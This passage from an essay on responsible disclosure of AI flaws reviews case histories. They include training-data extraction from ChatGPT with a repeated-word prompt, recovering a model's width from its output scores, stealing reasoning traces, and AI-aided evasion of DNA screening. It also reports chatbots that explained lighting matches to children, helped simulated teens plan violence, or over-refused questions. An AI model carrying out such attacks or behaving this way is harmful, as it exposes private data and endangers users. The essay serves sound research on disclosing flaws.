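- how easily others can discover it

The framework compares what a jailbreak enables with what attackers can already do without it. SecurityBrief UK describes an example in which a model helps someone find a particular software flaw. This would have been a major gain for an attacker before the flaw became public, but it is no gain now because ordinary scanners and existing models can find the same flaw.

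This is sensible, but it means a jailbreak's grade can fall while the report awaits assessment. A developer that takes six months to assess a jailbreak might grade it as minor because rival models have become as capable, even if its own safeguards are no better. Grading each report by the situation on the day it arrived would prevent this.

The framework is also of little use for flaws that involve no attacker. A chatbot that recommends twice the correct dose of a medicine for a child would score close to zero, because the error gives attackers no new abilities. A better scale for such flaws would be based on how badly the error can hurt someone, how often it happens and how many people rely on the answer.

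### Legal risks for researchers and developers

Researchers can break a developer's rules just by testing its model. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. A script that sends a chatbot thousands of medical questions could count as automated data collection. Asking for dangerous answers may also violate the usage policy, even if the researcher only wants to see whether the model refuses. The developer could sue the researcher or, more simply, close their account, which would end the study.

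The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and his co-authors also want a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers from account bans. Security researchers often have a legal safe harbour, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover jailbreaks, because many security programmes exclude them.

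Developers can offer researchers legal protection without accepting every report into a bounty programme. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised safe harbour for research on model behaviour that followed its policy, though it paid no bounty for such findings and directed them to a separate form. Longpre and Appel say many researchers don't report the flaws they find, but they give no figure, and fear of legal action is only one of the obstacles they describe.

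Developers may also worry that if someone sues over harm from a chatbot, an old report of the same flaw could help show that the company knew about the danger and was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives developers a reason to leave reports unanswered. As evidence that the industry worries about liability, they cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism.

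This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Not replying would also be a poor defence, because the researcher still has a copy of the email and a court might be more sympathetic to a company that investigated promptly.

### Telling the other developers

A developer that receives a report of a flaw affecting several developers could warn the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has arranged an agreement that lets its members share such information. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders don't know how often the members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish figures.

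Researchers can't currently assume that a report to OpenAI will reach Google. The safest course is to report the flaw to each developer separately, on terms that allow reporting it to the others. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. That is a burden for a volunteer, but it is short compared with the months researchers spend on a paper.

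### What the law adds

European law already requires some companies to have a process for outside reports. Longpre and colleagues give as examples the NIS 2 Directive, which applies to operators of critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to software manufacturers. Both laws concern security vulnerabilities. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems, but an incident normally means harm has already occurred. A researcher who discovers the fever medicine error before any child receives the wrong dose has found a hazard, so her email would not by itself be an incident for the company to report.

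In June 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that covers more than security flaws, Knight reports. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of them. If the database recorded when each developer received a report, outsiders could check whether the developer already knew about a flaw when a paper on it appeared.

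## What developers did with findings they received before and at publication

No public database yet records when developers received reports of flaws, so the dates have to come from research papers, company posts and news coverage. To judge what a warning achieved, outsiders need to know when researchers found the flaw, when they told the developer, what the developer changed, when the finding became public and whether anyone repeated the test afterwards. One of these facts is often missing, even for well-known cases.

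### Training data recovered from ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when told to repeat a word several times. On 31 July, his team found long passages from its answers in The Pile, a public collection of text, and realized that the model was reproducing its training data. The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, describes a version of the attack in which they asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. ChatGPT drifted into other text, and one answer contained a real email address and phone number.

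Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than ten thousand memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. They confirmed the memorisation by finding exact matches in nine terabytes of public web text. Earlier methods had found almost no memorisation in ChatGPT because its training as a chat assistant hid it. The new attack made the model release training data 150 times as often. OpenAI would probably have missed the flaw with the standard tests of the time, so it had good reason to want an outside report.

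The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, 50 days after Nasr first saw the behaviour and 30 days after they understood it. They then waited the usual 90 days and published on 28 November. The method was already public by the time they sent the draft. Other researchers had independently found it in early August, and one had posted about it on Twitter, but they didn't realise that the text it produced was training data.

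OpenAI blocked the attack, though the date of its fix is unclear. When the paper came out, a reporter tried the prompt on ChatGPT, which refused it, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. A reporter for The Decoder tried the attack on a version of the same model through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and apparently still succeeded, according to *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. Both results can be right, because a filter on OpenAI's own product doesn't necessarily protect every service that runs the model. Researchers who report a flaw should ask the developer which services its fix covers.

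A refusal also shows only that one attack no longer works. In their blog post, the researchers distinguish an exploit, a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A filter for repeated words stops the exploit, but the model has still memorised the training data, and a different prompt might extract it. OpenAI has long since replaced the tested model in ChatGPT with newer ones, but these may also be vulnerable, since the team had found some memorised text in every model it had studied.

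### A model's size, worked out from its answers

Several of the same researchers soon found that commercial models were also leaking their width, *h*. In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token it might produce next, and there may be 100,000 possible tokens. Companies often keep the width secret because it gives competitors a clue to the model's total size.

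A list of 100,000 scores looks as if it could vary in 100,000 ways, but the model computed it from only *h* numbers, so it can vary in only *h* ways. An outsider can collect such lists for many random prompts and put them side by side in a table, Q. The first *h* lists are normally independent of one another, and every later one is a combination of those. The number of independent lists, which mathematicians call the rank of the table, therefore gives the width:

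h = rank(Q)

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first checked this on open models. For one with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising at exactly 2,048, no matter how many prompts they added.

Commercial interfaces did not show customers the full list of scores, but OpenAI and Google let them raise the chances of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the few most likely ones. The researchers could rebuild the full list by raising a few tokens at a time until they had covered the whole vocabulary. They recovered the complete last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000 for the cheaper of the two versions they tested.

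According to the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had known the basic method since 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They had a working attack in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there.

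OpenAI was unusually involved in the research. It gave permission before the researchers attacked its models, confirmed that their numbers were right and asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5-turbo. They agreed and deleted the data. They did publish the widths of ada and babbage, partly because OpenAI had retired both models and publishing the numbers could no longer do harm. People usually criticize research when the models it tested have been replaced, but here the replacement allowed the researchers to publish more.

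Google changed its interface after the 90-day disclosure window, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out that month and later appeared in the ICML proceedings, so both companies acted before the peer-reviewed version existed. Their main change was to limit requests that used both features at once. The attack is still possible without combining them but costs about ten times as much. If that applied to GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack would cost perhaps $20,000 instead of $2,000, which might deter a student but not a rival company. Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never let customers adjust the probabilities of individual tokens.

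This case may have gone unusually smoothly. One author worked at OpenAI and several at Google DeepMind, so the team had little need for a public reporting form. Keeping the vulnerability secret for much longer would also have achieved little, because a separate group discovered it at about the same time.

### One vulnerability, two reports

Many newer models produce a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through a problem before answering, and companies often hide it from customers. In May 2026, a researcher named Green told the companies that these traces were interchangeable, which could allow someone to reuse a trace outside the conversation it came from. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Green said that the companies did not acknowledge "any security implications".

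That paper, published in August, turned the weakness into a working attack and tried it on reasoning traces in public datasets. The attack recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords, access keys and other credentials. Before publication, the researchers sent the method and their first results to the affected developers, to Microsoft and to Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Every developer acknowledged the report, and afterwards the researchers could no longer carry out the attack.

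The most likely reason for the different response is that a list of leaked passwords is harder to dismiss than a warning that data might leak. But the developers may already have been preparing a change, or a second report may have got more attention simply because it followed the first. The team's failed attempts are a useful retest of the attack, but they don't show what the developers changed or whether another version would work.

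Researchers face a difficult trade-off between reporting early and gathering stronger evidence first. Green reported early and got no fix. The later team produced evidence that the developers took seriously, but doing so took more work and meant handling strangers' passwords in an isolated system. A reasonable compromise is to report the weakness at once and send the stronger evidence when it is ready.

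### Two developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a Claude model to play users in invented situations. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

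GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was much more resistant, but in one conversation it went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed their doctor was poisoning them. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude models in turn and found that they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. Claude was also easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

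Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August, though the date of the exchange is unclear. Their stated aim was to avoid serious misunderstandings, not to allow time for fixes. The findings appeared about eight weeks after the last tests. By then, OpenAI's tested models already had a successor, GPT-5, which launched in early August. Even without peer review, a company can release a new model in the time it takes to write a report.

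It is hard to tell whether the tests led to any fix. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 resisted misuse better and flattered users less than its earlier models, which Anthropic had found weak in both areas. But it described Anthropic's findings as broadly in line with its existing priorities and attributed part of the improvement to a new training method. OpenAI had probably done most of that work before the tests, since GPT-5 launched only about a month after them. Its claim of improvement would be more convincing if Anthropic had rerun the same conversations on GPT-5.

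Both companies had also switched off some filters for the exercise and tested the models without the rest of the product. Users of ChatGPT or Claude might therefore have been better protected than the results suggest. The people who train the models could still use the findings, because filters may fail.

### A fix before the journal article

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has ordered genes for a dangerous protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could help someone get past these checks. They used open-source design software to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, as Heise's *Study* reports, and thousands got through.

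Before publication, the team told the people who could repair the software and worked privately with them for months. Four commercial DNA synthesis companies helped with the tests and patches, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on the website of co-author Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper on 2 October 2025, after the new software was in use.

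After the patches, 3% of the variants that seemed most dangerous still got through. That figure doesn't apply to all 75,000 variants, only to those that Wittmann and colleagues describe as more likely to work like the natural protein. The designs existed only on a computer, so nobody knows how many would have worked, or how great the danger was before or after the patches.

One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that provides journalists with scientists' comments, also pointed out a longer-term gap in the software, which screens for known proteins of concern. Future AI tools might produce a dangerous protein that doesn't resemble any of them, and predicting such proteins is much harder than updating a database.

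This case fits the four-step argument less well than any of the others. The study went through peer review at one of the world's most selective journals, but the delay did not hold up the fix, because the companies that needed the results were helping to produce them. The researchers also chose the right people to tell, because developers of open-source design software can't recall copies already downloaded, while anyone ordering DNA still has to go through a company that can refuse the order.

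### Controlled access to hazardous data

A scientific paper should normally contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, but Wittmann and colleagues described theirs in general terms and withheld the sensitive data and code. Publishing everything would have revealed a list of sequences that the old software missed, and a shorter list that the new software still misses. Researchers who need this material can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, which checks who they are and why they want it.

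With controlled access, a company that develops screening software can still test it against the hardest cases, and a sceptical scientist can still check the 97% figure. By contrast, no reader can obtain the width of GPT-3.5-turbo from Carlini and colleagues, because they deleted it. An independent organisation is a better choice to control the data than the companies whose software failed, because those companies could refuse access to their critics.

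Under controlled access, honest researchers have to wait for approval, which may be harder to get for those without a well-known employer, and fewer people will check the results. The protection is also limited, because the design software is open source and a capable team might be able to generate similar data. Controlled access can still be worthwhile because it removes the easiest route to such data and gives other companies time to update their systems.

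Authors have to decide on such restrictions before they post the first preprint. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated earlier research with newer models and produced a different kind of hazardous list. It contains the names of nonexistent software packages that language models sometimes tell users to install when they write code for them. An attacker can create a malicious package under one of these names and wait for someone to install it.

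On 29 April 2026, the paper's author sent the list privately to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and to Socket, a security company, and both reviewed it. The security mailbox of npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript, no longer accepted outside reports. The current version of the paper prints no name that an outsider could still register, but earlier versions had already made some public, in a table of ten and a few further examples.

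The author told PyPI and Socket first and planned to share with each AI developer its own results later. That order was sensible because a registry can block a dangerous name for everyone, while each AI developer can only try to stop its own model from suggesting it.

### The teddy bear that explained matches

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys every year before Christmas. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) included toys with built-in chatbots. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o. Kumma told testers how to find and light matches and talked in detail about sex.

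PIRG released the report on 13 November 2025 (Werner, 2025, *Annual "Trouble in Toyland" Report Warns AI Toys Pose Growing Safety, Privacy*), and within a week OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* puts the suspension one day after the report. However, an NPR story dated 20 November and carried by Michigan Public (2025) puts it "earlier this week", which would be at least four days after the report.

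FoloToy stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit of the whole range, according to a statement to PIRG quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. PIRG told its supporters in an email that FoloToy had done so "as a direct result of our report". PIRG benefits from this claim, but it is believable because FoloToy had been selling the bear without any sign of an audit until the report came out.

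By December, the bear was back on sale. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. This is one of the few cases where the people who found a flaw later published what had changed. PIRG's retest covered the worst answers from the first test, though, and safeguards still worked better on some AI toys than on others.

It is unclear whether PIRG warned FoloToy or OpenAI before 13 November. If it didn't, children may have kept talking to the bear for weeks while PIRG prepared the report. As with the fever medicine error, there was no reason to keep the finding from parents or from OpenAI. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a week of the bad publicity, and it could have done so just as quickly after an email, provided someone read it and took it seriously.

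### Ten chatbots and a promise of improvement

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, published a test of ten chatbots popular with teenagers. According to NDTV, the researchers posed as children in the US and Ireland who seemed to be planning violence such as a school shooting. They asked about weapons and possible targets, and in some conversations hinted at an extremist motive.

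Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to the security association ASIS International. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. The other two, Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude, refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses. CCDH argued from Claude's results that the other companies could have built similar safeguards. Comparing them with Claude is fairer than comparing them with a perfect chatbot, but the test doesn't show how often Claude also refused harmless questions.

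*Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026) includes the companies' replies. Meta told CNN it had made a fix but did not say what the fix was. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's answers, and Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and said conversations with its characters were fictional.

CNN must have contacted these companies by the time the coverage appeared, but it is unclear how long they had to respond. They may have improved their chatbots because of CNN's questions or already planned the changes. Meta's reply is the strongest hint that the warning had an effect, because the company described a fix rather than just a newer product. Google and OpenAI gave a version of the "older model" reply, which needs a rerun of the same test to support it.

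CCDH also said that the best result might not last, because Anthropic had recently dropped a long-standing safety pledge and Claude might behave differently if tested again. Slides published in May by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site, still gave the result as eight out of ten, two months after several of the companies had said that they had improved. A rerun would be cheap compared with the Oxford trial, since it needs no patients or control group, and parents could then see whether the old figure or the companies' assurances were more accurate.

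### Private notice compared with publicity

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a week of PIRG's report but took about three months to change its interface after the private report from Carlini and colleagues. These times don't show whether publicity works faster, because the actions differed in scope. A manager can decide to suspend one customer, but restricting a feature affects every customer who uses it, and Carlini and colleagues list several legitimate uses of the one they exploited. A fair comparison of public and private reporting would need similar flaws reported in different ways, which these cases don't include.

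Private notice also worked partly because the findings were going to be published. OpenAI knew in both of the early cases that a paper was coming, and in the second, Google and OpenAI made their changes only around the end of the 90 days, as one would expect if they were working to the publication date. The companies might have acted without a deadline, but these cases don't show that a private email is enough by itself.

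Public and private disclosure reach different people. When PIRG published, parents could take the bear away without waiting for OpenAI or FoloToy to act. But the public pressure fell mainly on one toy. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, called its removal "far from a systemic fix" and noted that shops still sold many other AI toys. Carlini and colleagues could privately warn even services they had not found to be vulnerable, which a newspaper would have had little reason to mention.

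Private notice led to a fix before the details were public in the cases of the model widths and the DNA screening, and apparently the reasoning traces. Publicity can only lead to a fix after the details are out, which did little harm in the case of the toy, though an earlier email might have brought the fix weeks sooner.

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often private notice works, because all of them are known only through someone's written account. Researchers whose report led to a fix have a natural place to say so in their paper. Outsiders never hear about a flaw if the developer fixes it quietly and nobody publishes it, or if the developer ignores the report and the researcher gives up. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI, which brought only an automated reply, is public because he chose to describe it.

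Retests are also rarer and shorter than they should be. The people who reported the flaw usually did the retest, and most retests took place within weeks of the fix, too early to catch a flaw that returns in a later model. PIRG can more easily repeat its tests because it publishes a toy report every year and can ask the next year's toys the same questions. Academic researchers have less reason to repeat an old test, since journals and conferences prefer new results, but *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* shows that a retest on newer models can be its own paper.

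| Case | Flaw found | Developer or company told | What changed | Finding public | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data from ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues | 11 July 2023, understood 31 July | 30 August 2023 | OpenAI blocked the attack on ChatGPT | 28 November 2023 | Journalists: blocked on ChatGPT, apparently not on Azure |
| Model widths, Carlini and colleagues | October–November 2023 | December 2023 | Google and OpenAI restricted their interfaces | March 2024 | None known |
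| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange, Bowman and colleagues and OpenAI | June–early July 2025 | Before publication, date unclear | OpenAI reported improvements in GPT-5, probably already under way | 27 August 2025 | No rerun by the other company known |
| DNA screening, Wittmann and colleagues | Months before publication | During the study | Companies updated their screening software | 2 October 2025, in *Science* | The researchers: 97% of the most dangerous sequences caught |
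| AI teddy bear, Murray and colleagues | Before 13 November 2025 | By publication, earlier contact unclear | OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which paused sales and changed the toy | 13 November 2025 | PIRG, December 2025: worst answers gone |
| Ten chatbots, CNN and CCDH | Before March 2026 | By publication, date unclear | Meta reported a fix, others new models or safety features | March 2026 | None known |
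| Reasoning traces, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* | By May 2026 | May 2026 by Green, later by the second team | The attack stopped working | August 2026 | The second team: could not repeat the attack |

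## How early notice affects the independence of research

Early notice helped produce several fixes, but it also gave developers some influence over the research. For instance, OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, and they agreed. Critics worry that a company will use early notice to soften a finding or stop its publication. How far it can do so depends on how much control the researchers have agreed to give it.

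### Four things a developer may receive

Researchers can tell a developer what they found, ask it to correct factual errors, or print its comments next to their results. They can also promise not to publish without its approval, or to delay publication if it asks. People often call all of this "review", but only those promises give the developer control over what readers see.

Suppose the researchers who tested the fever medicine chatbot write in their draft that it recommended too high a dose in 30 of 200 conversations where a parent gave the child's weight in pounds.

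| What the company receives | What it might do | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the finding | Add a filter | The chatbot failed in 30 of 200 conversations and now has a filter |
| A chance to correct facts | Show that 40 of the conversations, including 12 of the errors, reached a trial version it never released | The chatbot on sale failed in 18 of 160 conversations |
| A comment in print | Write that its next model converts pounds correctly | The original result and a company claim that nobody else has checked |
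| A right to approve or delay | Allow only "the chatbot occasionally confused units", or hold the paper until the next model is out | No error rate, or a warning that comes too late |

The company's correction lowers the error rate from 15% to about 11% and improves the paper. But only the company has the records, so the researchers should ask to see them. If they can't check the claim, they can publish both figures and explain the difference. The researchers also decide what counts as an error, and a company's objection to the word "dangerous" does not identify a factual mistake.

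A company's right to approve reports before publication can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose ten teams test a company's models and five of them find a serious flaw. If the company approves all the favourable reports but only one of the others, readers see six reports, and only one describes a serious flaw, although half the teams found one. Readers can't correct for this, because they don't know how many reports the company refused. Even if the company never refuses a report, researchers may leave out criticism that they expect it to reject.

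### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Organisations that test models before release need the developer's cooperation, so they have less freedom than an academic with an ordinary account. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said the other reports on its website had not needed this approval. OpenAI may only have wanted to protect its secrets, but readers can't tell whether its staff removed anything else. Because METR disclosed the arrangement, readers can at least take it into account.

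According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers don't guarantee that they will act on FAR.AI's findings. An evaluator that can neither publish freely nor require a fix has little influence if the developer does nothing.

Some NDAs in reporting programmes require the company's consent to publish, which amounts to a permanent right of approval. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes the general objection in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* by presenting a talk by Kendra Albert. Albert argued that legal agreements about disclosure silence researchers while companies leave vulnerabilities unfixed, the outcome that the responsible disclosure movement of the early 2000s was supposed to prevent.

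Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare these NDAs with older practice in computer security, where researchers accepted an embargo of a few months and could still warn other affected parties privately. A consent clause can block publication permanently, whereas an embargo with an end date only delays it.

### Conversation patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer can also influence a study by supplying its data. On 31 August 2026, Axios reported on a study by Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that examines how AI models behave. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It tested dozens of models for 14 kinds of behaviour related to mental health.

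To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their customers' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. The scan covered a week of chats, according to Axios' newsletter. Transluce also worked with Google to understand how people use its models.

There is a good reason to accept such help. The Oxford researchers found that simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones. A simulated person in crisis could be just as unrealistic. Companies can see how people in crisis write to their chatbots, but sharing those conversations would expose very private information, so anonymised patterns are a reasonable compromise.

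The disadvantage is that Transluce depended on the companies' scans. If the scans missed people who only hint at suicide, the simulated users may have been too direct, and the models may have looked safer than they are. This is a real possibility. Axios notes that other research suggests chatbots recognise open statements of suicidal intent better than subtle signs in long conversations. A week of chats could also miss delusions that develop over months. Both errors could happen even if the companies were honest. Transluce may also want more data for its next study, which would give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

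The results don't look softened. The leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to write farewell notes or stories about suicide for users whose distress should have been apparent. OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress", while Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards hold up and where they can improve.

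Transluce could test how much its results depend on the companies' data by repeating a sample of the conversations with simulated users built without it. If the models' failure rates stayed about the same, the data would matter little, but if they changed, readers would need to know which conclusions relied on it. Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of the year, so others may be able to make this comparison too.

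### The Megamos Crypto case

A company without any right of approval can still try to stop publication in court. A well-known example involves immobilisers, which stop a car's engine from starting unless they recognise a chip in the key. In 2012, three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands studied Megamos Crypto, a chip used in many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. The local police had told them that nobody could explain how some cars were being stolen.

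*Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes three ways to recover a chip's secret key. One took 30 minutes with access to the car and its key. Another took a few minutes on a laptop if the car maker had chosen a weak secret key, after the attacker had prepared a very large table. The third exploited the secret algorithm that the chip and the car use to recognise each other.

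According to Communications of the ACM (2013), Thales designed the algorithm and licensed it to EM Microelectronic, which made the chip. Delphi built the chip into a complete immobiliser, which it sold to Volkswagen and other car makers. The researchers told EM about the weaknesses in November 2012, nine months before they planned to publish at USENIX Security. The usual notice for hardware was six months. They insisted from the start that EM inform its own customers, according to a news article archived by News Sniffer, but Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013.

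Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham that February, so Volkswagen could sue in England. Volkswagen asked the researchers to remove the secret material from the paper, but they refused, arguing that the public had a right to know about the weaknesses, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*. The High Court had to decide whether they could publish an algorithm that its owner treated as a trade secret. They had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a product costing about €1,000 that is used to make car keys. The judge thought that Tango's maker had probably misused the secret and that the researchers should have realised this.

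On 25 June, 33 days after Volkswagen heard of the paper, the judge granted an interim injunction, a ban that lasts until a full trial. He recognised the value of academic free speech but gave priority to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a professor of information security, criticised the decision in an article that the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length. The judge had described responsible disclosure as telling the manufacturer in advance. They objected that this left out an essential part, the publication date that researchers set at the start. Without a date, the companies in a long supply chain have little reason to hurry. The judge accepted that the researchers were not to blame for Volkswagen's late discovery, but criticised them for refusing to wait longer.

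The researchers withdrew the paper. Verdult gave a talk at the conference in August but could not cover the technical core, according to the conference's page on the paper. The University of Birmingham postponed publication "in any form" while it took further advice, ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists* reports. This went further than the injunction, which covered only key sections of the paper. Two of the three weaknesses were not in dispute. Some car owners could have protected themselves against one of the attacks by changing a setting on the chip with a suitable reader, but the paper explaining how to do this did not appear for another two years.

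According to Garcia in *Automotive Cyber Security*, the parties eventually settled without any admission of liability, and the paper came out in August 2015 with minor redactions. The period between notice and publication had grown from nine months to 33. In *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, Verdult and Garcia (2015) wrote that they understood there were now measures against two of the attacks. Countering the third would require a new algorithm. They also decided not to release their most advanced attack software.

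The advance notice probably gave Volkswagen the chance to sue. A written promise from EM not to interfere wouldn't have prevented the lawsuit, because EM didn't bring it. Only the law could have protected the researchers from everyone else in the supply chain, and the law varied by country. In 2008, the chip maker NXP had sued researchers at the same Dutch university over a paper on a weak travel-card chip. According to Communications of the ACM, a Dutch judge allowed publication on grounds of free expression and found that the researchers had handled the disclosure carefully.

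Most chatbot studies are less likely to face such an injunction, since researchers publish only the product's answers to ordinary questions. A paper that reveals a hidden system prompt or a model's secret width is closer to the Megamos case. Researchers may also avoid lawful work because they are unsure what the law allows. *Above the Parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), a study of security researchers' experiences of legal risk, describes how overly broad anti-hacking laws discourage good-faith research.

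### The case for telling the developer anyway

The Megamos case gives researchers a reason to publish without telling anyone first, since Volkswagen could not have banned a paper that was already public. But car thieves would then have learned of the method at the same time as the car makers, and even the companies that wanted to repair their products would have had no head start.

Garcia took part in other disclosures that went much better. In 2012, his team told NXP about weaknesses in its Hitag2 immobiliser chip six months before publication. NXP, which had tried to stop the travel-card paper four years earlier, confirmed the findings and discussed ways to reduce the danger. In December 2015, Garcia and other researchers told Volkswagen that attackers could copy the remote controls that unlock many of its cars. Volkswagen, which had obtained an injunction in 2013, did not prevent publication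 this time. The company was taking steps against the problem when the paper appeared the following August, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Millions of Volkswagens Can Be Unlocked by Hackers*. These are a few cases from one group of researchers, but they show that a warning does not normally lead to a lawsuit.

Early notice can also improve the research. In the invented draft, the company found 40 conversations that didn't belong in the results. Referees couldn't have caught this error because they don't have the company's records. Independence matters because it leads to reliable findings that protect people, so leaving users in danger for months to avoid emailing the company would defeat the purpose of independence.

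### Repairs that cover only the tested prompts

Another objection is that a developer with advance notice will fix the examples in the report but not the underlying flaw. An engineer could block the exact questions about fever medicine, and the chatbot would pass the researchers' test while still giving the wrong dose to parents who word the question differently. When the researchers publish, journalists would try the printed prompts, get correct answers and conclude that the problem is fixed.

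Developers can also make this narrow repair after publication, when the prompts are in the paper, so keeping quiet beforehand only postpones it. Waiting may make the demonstration more convincing when the paper is published, but dated records of the original answers can show what happened without leaving users at risk.

Researchers can detect a narrow repair by holding back part of the test. Suppose they have 150 ways of asking about a dose in pounds. They choose 100 at random to send to the company and keep the other 50. After the company reports a fix, they run both sets again.

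| Share of wrong doses | Before the fix | After a narrow repair | After a general repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts sent to the company | 60% | 1% | 2% |
| 50 prompts held back | 60% | 55% | 3% |

The researchers need to run every prompt several times before they report the flaw. If they chose prompts based on a single failure, some would produce correct answers the next time by chance, and the company would seem to have improved its model without changing anything. They should also include ordinary questions that the chatbot used to answer correctly. A filter that refuses every question about children's medicine would pass the first test, but it would be a poor repair because it would block these questions too.

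Some readers may suspect that the researchers wrote harder prompts after the company had fixed the first set. Researchers can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the held-back prompts with their first report and releasing the prompts after the retest. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Verdult and colleagues published the hash of their banned Megamos paper in 2013 so that they could later prove what it had contained without revealing it at the time.

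With only 50 held-back prompts, this method could show no failures in a single run even if the true failure rate were about 6%. The prompts also become less useful after a retest because the company's servers record them, so researchers who plan several retests should use a fresh batch each time. And a random sample resembles the prompts that the company received, so it can't show whether the fix works for very different questions. To test that, the researchers could hold back a whole category, such as questions from British parents who give a child's weight in stones.

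Researchers should hold back examples only of flaws the company already knows about. If they find two separate ways to extract customers' private messages, they should report both at once, because keeping one secret as a test would leave customers exposed to it.

Transluce's results also show why the choice of measurement matters. Newer models often advise a user to seek help and then write the harmful material anyway. A test that only checked for mention of a helpline would count this as a complete success. Once Transluce releases its tools, developers could train their models to do well on the test conversations, so keeping some of the simulated users private would be sensible.

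### Terms for the first email

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by stating their terms in the first email. The email should give the publication date and say that the company may correct facts if it sends evidence by a certain day, but has no right to approve the text. It can also offer to print a short comment under the company's name. If the researchers would accept a delay for a particular reason, such as a nearly finished fix for an attack, the email should say so.

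A published log then shows readers how the company responded. In the fever medicine case, it might look like this:

| Day | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
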